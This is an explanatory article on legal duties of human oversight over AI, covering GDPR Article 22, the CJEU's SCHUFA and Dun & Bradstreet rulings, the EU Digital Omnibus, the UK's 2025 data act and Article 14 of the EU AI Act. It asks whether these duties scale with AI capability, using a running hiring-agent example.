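# Legal duties of human oversight over AI, and whether they scale with AI capability

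## What does it mean for a law to require human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise a running AI system and can understand, correct and stop it. Several bodies of law now require some version of this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Diplomats and military lawyers have developed a doctrine of "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) refers to more than forty government policies that require a person to oversee or take part in an algorithm's decisions.

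Most of these duties depend on what people use a system for. A program that sorts job applicants attracts strict duties in the EU, while the same program planning a holiday attracts few or none. But the systems' abilities are changing quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. This raises the question of whether a duty tied to the use of a system still fits when one model serves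 thousands of uses and its successor, a few months later, can do much more.

Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications a day. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages) reads and ranks them, and one employee has two hours to review the result, which allows 18 seconds per applicant. Whether this amounts to human oversight depends first on what the software does with the applications on a day when the employee is ill.

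### Gates and switches

Engineers and lawyers often speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by the person's causal role in the decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

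The employee is in the loop if no rejection is sent until she clicks "approve", so the applicants wait if she is ill. She is in the loop even if she normally approves all 400 without reading one, because Baum and Laux count any compulsory sign-off, however routine. She is on the loop if the agent sends the rejections at six o'clock unless she objects, because they then go out even if she is away. An influential older scale of automation places these two arrangements on adjacent levels, as if they differed only slightly in how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, and for a lawmaker they seem right, because the arrangement determines whether decisions take effect when the human is absent.

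Crootof and colleagues instead count anyone who can intervene in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including someone who holds a veto. Under either definition, whether a human is in the loop depends on which process is meant. They give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the cabin, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. Similarly, in hiring, a manager who interviews the agent's top ten candidates is clearly in the loop for the job offer, but perhaps nobody is in the loop for the rejection of the other 390 applicants.

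On-the-loop supervision can take place during, after or before the action. During the action (Baum and Laux call this synchronous), a person watches the system work and can step in at once. After the action (asynchronous), a person reviews the logs every day or week and adjusts the system, which helps future applicants but not those it has already turned away. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a similar case, where tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and comment on the quality of its answers. Before the action (anticipatory), a person sets limits on what the system may do, such as never marking down a career break. Baum and Laux accept this as supervision, rather than just design, only if the person can see how the limits work in practice and revise them.

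A delayed review can still count as synchronous. If the employer holds back a day's rejections until the employee has gone through them in the evening, Baum and Laux class her review as synchronous with a delay, because she can still correct a rejection before the letter reaches the applicant.

A self-driving car can combine nearly all of these arrangements. If the car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If the car picks its own route around traffic but the driver can overrule it, the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but the driver can supervise it before the action by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Baum and Laux suspect that this last type of supervision will stay workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale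 for a person to oversee by watching live or reading logs, though they leave the full argument for later work.

None of this yet amounts to oversight in the sense that a statute intends. For that, Baum and Laux require a person who is prepared for the role, consciously monitors the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" 400 times without exercising judgment is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. Baum and Laux also hold that a person acting as an overseer is always on the loop, outside the chain of decision. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 GDPR points to a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect, while Article 14 of the AI Act points to a person who can intervene effectively. This is a little too neat as a description of legislation. Crootof and colleagues note that lawmakers in both the EU and Colorado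 have required people to verify facial-recognition matches, an approval step meant to catch mistakes. One person can also hold both roles, as Baum and Laux accept, though they warn that people who help run a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it.

### Capability, autonomy, risk and supervision

Arguments about oversight tend to conflate four things. Capability is what a system can do, whatever its use. Autonomy is how far it may act without a person's approval. The risk of a use is the harm that could result when the system does a particular job, and how likely that harm is. The quality of supervision is how well the people in charge can notice and correct problems.

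The employer could change any one of these without changing the others. Switching to a stronger model would raise capability. Letting the agent send rejections by itself would raise autonomy, even if the model stayed the same. Using the agent to sort suggestions for the canteen menu instead of job applications would lower the risk. Adding three more reviewers for the job applications, with two hours each, would give every applicant 72 seconds of review and probably improve supervision.

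People often confuse autonomy with capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the designer decides how autonomous an agent is. A designer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer has little more than an emergency stop.

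Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view at the oil company ExxonMobil in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task and still need a signature first. In their scheme, capability sets only the maximum freedom an agent may have. How much it gets depends on matters such as whether a person could undo its mistakes. A person can restore an earlier version after an agent commits changes to a code repository, but there is no earlier version to restore after an agent sends commands to a chemical plant.

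According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A law that based its oversight duties on autonomy but measured it with those benchmarks would in effect regulate capability. It would miss a weak agent that runs with nobody monitoring it.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best data on how an AI agent's autonomy can differ from the risk of its actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was working properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's own ratings of one company's traffic from late 2025 and early 2026, so the exact scores deserve little trust,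 but the pattern would be hard to explain if risk and autonomy were the same thing. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

Autonomy and supervision are harder to separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes rarer or weaker. Anthropic's figures on its coding agent complicate this somewhat. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This suggests a shift from approving each action in advance to stopping the agent when necessary. Anthropic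 interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and they may well be, but their frequency doesn't show whether users caught the errors that mattered.

The last of the four is the quality of supervision, which is the easiest to assume and the hardest to demonstrate. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists what an overseer needs to achieve this: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to affect what the system does, self-control and fitting intentions. Our employee has the power, because there is a button, but 18 seconds hardly gives her time to gain the knowledge. Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop behind 73 per cent of the actions it sampled, but that figure measures only human presence. In *AI Agents Push Humans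 Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress that presence does not make oversight reliable. Agents produce steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, and people who face a stream of approval requests stop checking them closely.

### What the person is there for

Supervision also needs a purpose, and laws are often vague about what it is. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely say what the human should achieve. They identify nine possible purposes, four of which recur in the law of AI oversight.

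The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to catch errors. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims, and for a time it accused people and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the reviewers helped. They evidently helped a lot, but many false accusations still got past them.

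Another purpose is to respect the dignity of the person whom the decision affects. Some hold that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats them as an object, and that they are owed a human decision-maker for that reason alone. A more modest version says that the human has to contribute something, such as attention to individual circumstances or a chance for the person to respond. Neither version applies in every setting. Dignity is no reason to require a human decision about shooting down an incoming missile, but Crootof and colleagues suggest that a defendant may be owed a human decision at sentencing, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than the judge. As systems become more accurate, the case for having a human correct errors weakens, while the case based on dignity stays about the same.

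A human may also be there to answer for the outcome. That is fair when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what Elish and Hwang, cited by Crootof and colleagues, call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for something beyond their control. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the on-screen notice was in small type. The US Navy found the captain at fault, and nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system is known to have faced any consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that British and EU law leave room for this kind of scapegoating because they focus on certain human-machine arrangements that often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

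Oversight can also mean the power to stop a system. A pilot can take over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive, and an operator can shut down a malfunctioning system. The person in charge needs little insight into individual decisions, but does need a warning early enough to act on.

The remaining five purposes are to give reasons for a decision, slow a process down, help users deal with the machine, preserve a job that would otherwise disappear, or simply show that somebody has done something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there for that last reason.

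A duty can serve one of these purposes and fail another, because each requires something different from the person. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human can correct errors only if they can change the result. To justify a decision, the human needs insight into it but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge only has to be present. With 18 seconds per applicant, the employee can sign off on the ranking. She might well notice that the agent has rejected every woman who applied that day, and switch it off, but she is unlikely to spot the one good candidate whose unusual career the agent misread. Her employer could improve her chances of catching such mistakes by sending her only the 40 closest cases, at three minutes each, but then no human would review the other 360 applicants.

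## What does the GDPR forbid when a decision is "solely automated"?

In the EU, the work of the employee who has 18 seconds per applicant may determine whether her employer can legally reject people this way. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, mostly governs how organisations collect and use personal data, but Article 22 also gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

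Article 22 restricts what an organisation may do when no person has taken a real part in a decision, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the machine. An employer can therefore avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer, though it doesn't necessarily have a reason to give that reviewer much time. As a result, much of the argument over Article 22 is about which reviewers count as taking a real part in the decision.

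### From the 1995 Directive to Article 22

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than modern AI. A 1978 French statute barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of them, such as their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct.

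The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting the Directive. In 1990 it worried that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The second concern is about people who defer to the computer, yet the Directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the GDPR kept the word.

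The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, made the rule bind organisations directly, without needing a national statute. It dropped the requirement that the processing be meant to evaluate someone's personal aspects. It added consent as an exception, restricted the use of sensitive data and gave people an explicit right to human intervention.

### What triggers it, and what the exceptions allow

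Article 22 applies only when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Cancelling someone's welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. An AI agent's rejection of a job application clearly has such an effect. However capable the agent was, Article 22 would not apply if it were only sorting suggestions for the canteen menu, because that has no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

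An organisation may take such a decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is unlikely to help our employer. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, point out that someone who refuses consent to credit scoring will probably suffer for it, so consent isn't freely given. A job applicant is in much the same position.

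Necessity is a more promising argument for the employer. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, then called the Article 29 Working Party, were revised in 2018 and give the example of a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. Such a business may need to sift out irrelevant applications automatically to reach a shortlist. But the regulators also held that automating a decision isn't "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. A three-minute human review of each of our employer's 400 daily applicants would take 20 hours of work a day, or two to three full-time staff. Many large employers could afford that, so the claim of necessity looks weak.

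Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set out its own safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, additionally require explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards.

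### Review that is more than a token

The Working Party's guidelines also contain the standard test for human involvement. The organisation must make sure that human review of the decision is meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a computer's profile to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

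The employee passes part of this test, because she can overrule the agent and, let's assume, knows enough about the jobs to do so sensibly. But she can't consider all the relevant data about an applicant in 18 seconds, and probably can't even read the CV. If she just clicks "approve" 400 times, she is in the loop as Baum and Laux define it, but all the rejections would be solely automated under the regulators' test.

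If her employer sent her only the 40 closest cases, she might well make a real decision on each. The agent alone would reject many of the other 360 applicants, and Article 22 would apply to each of those rejections. Two applicants for the same job could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the software rated their cases as close.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, when it ruled on claims that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed. It found that Uber had failed to show that its staff had played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions, so Article 22 applied.

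The burden of proof matters in cases like this because a driver can't tell whether an employee spent an hour on the file or just pressed a button, and the company holds the records. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. Beyond dismissals, the court ordered the companies to tell drivers more about automated systems that affected their work and income, including Ola's scores for how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

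### When a score is the decision

Uber ran the software and employed the reviewers. It is harder to say who made the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered this question on 7 December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21), its first judgment on Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) recounts that she asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked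 the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that a score counts as the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

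The Court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the lender alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the applicant that information, and the lender couldn't provide it because it hadn't calculated the score.

Some regulators and commentators expected the ruling to affect suppliers of predictive AI generally. Boardman and Lölfing, who advise companies on data protection, call this an overstatement, because the ruling covers only scores that a supplier's customers weigh heavily. They also doubt its factual premise because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts usually require lenders not to decide on the score alone. They are right about the wording of the judgment, but a contract term is weak evidence of how a bank's staff use the score.

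The Verfassungsblog article welcomes the ruling but notes that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how each bank uses it. This is awkward because SCHUFA must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how a customer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers also buy such scores. The article suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and points to US law, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used. This approach would be simpler, but it would also cover scores that nobody acts on.

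In recruitment, responsibility for the decision depends largely on who runs the software. If our employer runs the agent itself, it is responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, so there is no gap in legal protection for the Court to fill. If it buys scores from an assessment company that profiles applicants on its own account, the reasoning in SCHUFA could make that company a decision-maker too. A supplier of a general-purpose model is further removed from the decision, since it may never see the applicants or know that anyone is using its model for hiring.

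The Court returned to explanations in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

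The company couldn't simply cite trade secrets to avoid explaining, either. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. For our rejected applicant, a useful explanation might be that the agent would have ranked her among the top ten without the two-year gap in her CV. An employer can test that by running the agent again without the gap, although a language model may rank the same CV differently from one run to the next. Once the applicant knew the gap mattered, she could explain that she spent those years caring for a parent.

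### Do better systems bring more decisions under Article 22?

The test for a solely automated decision does not depend on the system's capability, and it applies equally to a simple spreadsheet and the most advanced model. But under SCHUFA, the answer depends on how strongly people rely on a result, and they have more reason to rely on results that are usually right. Better systems could therefore bring more decisions under Article 22 without any change in the law.

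Suppose every application has a correct answer, reject or keep. The agent finds it 95 per cent of the time and the employee, given enough time, 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 56 of the day's 400 applications. The agent will be right on 38 of those and the employee on 18. If the agent is instead right 99 per cent of the time, they will disagree on 43 applications, and the employee will be right on only four of them.

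Unless she can tell which four, it is sensible for her to follow the agent every time. Her employer may well tell her to, since most of her corrections would introduce errors. She would then almost never override the agent, and her record would look much like that of the lender that refused nearly everyone with a low score. The real numbers would be messier, because hiring rarely has a single correct answer and people and machines often make the same mistakes, but she would still have an incentive to follow the agent.

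A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped deciding, though. If the employee and the agent were each right 99 per cent of the time and worked independently, they would agree on about 98 per cent of applications, even though she was making real decisions. A court would have to consider how she reached her view as well as how often she overrode the agent. This is close to the regulators' test, which is whether she looked at the evidence and had some actual influence on the outcome.

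People can also over-rely on poor systems (automation bias), and an organisation may follow a mediocre score because checking it costs too much. Michigan's reviewers let through many of the false fraud accusations that the MIDAS system produced. In SCHUFA, the legal test was how the lender used the score, not how accurate it was. Whether good or bad, a score counts as a decision if a bank follows it blindly, but not if it sits unread in a file.

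Better systems could take some decisions outside the scope of Article 22. If an agent can flag uncertain cases, the employer can send them to a person with time to think about them. More of the difficult cases would then get a real human decision, and more of the others would be automated.

The effect is plausible, but it arises from how people behave, and neither SCHUFA nor the Amsterdam rulings establish how large it is. Whether it is a flaw depends on why a human is involved. If the human is there to catch errors, it seems backwards for the law to apply more often as errors become rarer. But the purpose the Commission gave in 1990 was to keep people from losing all influence over decisions about them, and for that purpose the law should cover a machine that everyone obeys.

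The right to human intervention has the same problem, because a reviewer who hears an appeal has as much reason to trust a reliable system as one who checks its results beforehand. But the applicant can give the appeal reviewer information the system didn't have. That makes the right to express a point of view more valuable than it looks, and perhaps the part of Article 22 most likely to stay useful as systems improve.

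### The EU's proposal to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It also proposed widening the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's wording appears alongside later changes in a May 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026).

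The Commission argued mainly that the change would improve legal certainty. A person could make almost any decision about a loan or a job if the company hired enough staff. If that possibility alone means that automation isn't necessary, the contract exception hardly ever applies, and companies can't tell when it does. The change would keep people's rights to contest a decision and have a person review it.

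The case against the proposal is that "necessary" would no longer restrict automation much. A lender has to assess whether a borrower can repay, so some decision is always necessary for the contract. Comparing the machine with a human decision-maker forces the lender to justify automation. Without that comparison, the lender could automate simply to save money. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and treats the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

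The existing test could also become easier to meet as AI systems improve. Automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but human decision-making may increasingly not work as well. An employer could then argue that it needs automation because its staff make more mistakes. Under current law, greater capability could therefore bring more decisions within Article 22, as people rely more on AI, while making those decisions easier to justify under the contract exception. Under the Commission's wording, companies wouldn't need to argue that humans would do worse.

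The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position during the negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. By April the changes had returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps a prohibition with limited exceptions and the wording about a person's right. That text leaves the GDPR's exceptions unchanged and moves the looser reading of necessity to recital 38, a paragraph in the preamble.

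That makes a legal difference, because a recital guides the interpretation of an article but can't override it. Still, the recital would give companies much of what the Commission offered them. Under the recital in the Council of the EU's May text, a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. The employer in our example would then have to compare automated methods only with each other, and would no longer have to explain why it didn't hire more reviewers.

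The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted, among other things, the changes' effects assessed beforehand. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mainly covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and doesn't mention Article 22. The May text therefore indicates what the governments want on automated decisions, but the October wording may differ.

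Parliament seems more protective. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft by two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft had proposed. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Council only after it settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. This package will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that national leaders had set for agreement on all such packages, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

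### The UK's replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has now gone further than the Commission proposed. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it provides safeguards and otherwise complies with data protection law.

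The Act also defines "solely automated", which the EU left to regulators and courts. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the result of profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further. The reference to profiling is consistent with SCHUFA, because a person adds less to a decision that a profile has largely settled.

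In the UK, an organisation that makes significant, solely automated decisions must have safeguards that inform people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the rights under the EU's contract and consent exceptions. The main difference is that the UK generally permits such decisions.

After the change, a British employer could have the employee spend her two hours reviewing objections. The company could let the agent reject 360 applicants a day, tell them it had done so, and invite them to object. If one in 20 did, she would have 18 cases a day and more than six minutes for each, and she could read the applicant's own account. That is better review than 18 seconds for everybody, but only applicants who understand what happened and think it worth objecting would get it. Someone who has sent out 50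 applications may not bother.

The old approach still applies to sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not base a significant, solely automated decision even partly on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to all the processing involved, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and either is needed for a contract or has a basis in law. An employer would probably face this stricter rule if it let a tool's guess about candidates' ethnicity influence automatic rejections. When the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some tools guessed ethnicity from candidates' names. The regulator issued draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026.

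Section 80 sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. For law enforcement, only adverse effects make a decision significant. The police may also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An opportunity is much easier to provide than meaningful involvement. Our employee has 400 such opportunities a day, so under that definition her employer's process wouldn't be entirely automated even if she never read an application.

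Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The government could use this power to respond to new systems faster than by passing another Act, and to rule out approval of long lists at 18 seconds each. It could also declare a brief check sufficient, which would take decisions checked that way outside the safeguards.

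## What does the EU AI Act require for high-risk systems?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts agents that screen and rank CVs in this group. An employer can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a human reviewer a real part in every decision, but that doesn't take the employer outside the AI Act. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

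Under the AI Act, human oversight is one of the duties, and providing it does not remove the others. Article 14 covers how the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, builds it. Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it. For a hiring agent, neither article applies until 2 December 2027.

### What the provider must build

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Even thorough testing before release doesn't satisfy this rule. If a hiring agent sends each rejection letter as soon as it writes it, and nobody can hold the letters back or stop the agent, the provider has probably broken the rule before any employer has appointed a reviewer.

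The Act doesn't define "effectively". According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises the Act's requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. The employee with 400 applications a day has the authority, since she can overrule the agent. Good software could help her comprehension, but her working environment would still be bad because she has only two hours to review all 400.

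Article 14(2) says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. It also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a manager giving the hiring agent the CVs of current staff to decide whom to make redundant. Article 14 mainly serves two of the purposes that Crootof and colleagues identified, catching errors and stopping the system. It protects dignity only as one of many fundamental rights, and it does not give anyone a right to a human decision.

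Paragraph 3 covers how much oversight is enough and who supplies it. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build them in, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hiring agent, the provider might build in a delay that holds back the day's rejections until the evening, or instruct the employer to spend at least three minutes on each close case. Read literally, paragraph 3 lets a provider rely on instructions alone, which is cheaper for the provider but leaves the employer to find the staff.

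Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Here is how they might apply to the hiring agent.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider might build | The employer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A plain account of which CVs the agent ranks badly, and a daily chart of rejection rates | A reviewer who knows the jobs and reads the chart |
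| Stay aware of automation bias | A practice mode that contains deliberate mistakes | Regular practice, and no penalty for disagreeing with the agent |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons for each ranking, next to the relevant lines of the CV | Time to read both |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that restores a rejected applicant before the letter goes out | Authority to press it without asking a manager |
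| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | A stop control that also freezes letters in the queue | Another way to handle that day's applications |

The overseer must have these abilities, but Article 14 doesn't oblige her to use them in every case. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall results meet a set level of parity. Our employee could likewise compare the agent's rejection rates for men and women every evening. That would take her a few minutes and could reveal a bias too slight to notice by skimming CVs.

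Aggregate checks have limits because the fourth ability applies "in any particular situation". A system that let her adjust the overall pattern but not reverse an individual rejection would fit the text badly. The employer must also comply with the GDPR, under which each rejection that nobody had reviewed would still be solely automated.

### Two people for a biometric match

Most of Article 14 is about people being able to intervene, but paragraph 5 requires human confirmation before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match.

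The second check helps only if it is separate from the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they work independently, one false match in 100 gets past both, but if the second trusts the first, one in ten still does. Adding a second checker also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects one true match in ten, two independent checkers will both confirm 81 per cent of true matches, compared with 90 per cent for one checker.

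The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses of the technology, and the ones where a false match can do the most damage, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value. When police use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect, Article 26 still bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output, though review by one person could be enough to satisfy that requirement.

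### Does a more capable system need more oversight?

The Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but not explicitly with its capability. If the employer lets the agent send rejections by itself, its autonomy rises and oversight must increase too. But the clause doesn't directly require more oversight if the provider replaces the underlying model with a much more capable one and leaves the agent's permissions and job unchanged.

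Capability could still matter through "risks", because a system's abilities affect both the likelihood and the severity of harm. But greater capability can raise or lower the risk. If the agent wrongly rejects 5 per cent of 400 applicants a day, a stronger model that wrongly rejects 1 per cent would reduce the number of people affected from 20 a day to four. On those figures, greater capability would justify less oversight.

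The stronger model may also bring new risks. It might infer a pregnancy from a gap in a CV, or write such convincing reasons for a bad ranking that the employee stops questioning them. The provider has to deal with these risks because they arise from the agent's intended purpose, but not with the model's skill at chemistry, for example, unless somebody could foreseeably misuse a hiring tool for that. This makes sense for a law about particular uses, but the amount of oversight then depends on an estimate of the net effect on risk, which the provider is the first to make.

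The provider's duty to enable overseers to understand the system's "capacities and limitations" scales more directly with capability. An overseer has more to understand when the system can do more, and her knowledge goes out of date when the provider changes the model. METR found that the length of task AI can manage was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, a reviewer who trains once a year could end the year supervising an agent built on a model that manages tasks about ten times as long as when she trained.

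Greater capability can only increase this requirement, whereas it might reduce the oversight required for a system's "risks". But the requirement covers only "relevant" capacities, and a more capable system would mostly require more information and training. A provider could meet it with a longer manual and a new course while the employee still had 18 seconds per applicant. If the system became so complex that nobody could properly understand it, a strict reading would keep it off the market, since people could no longer oversee it effectively. The provider could argue against that reading by citing the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

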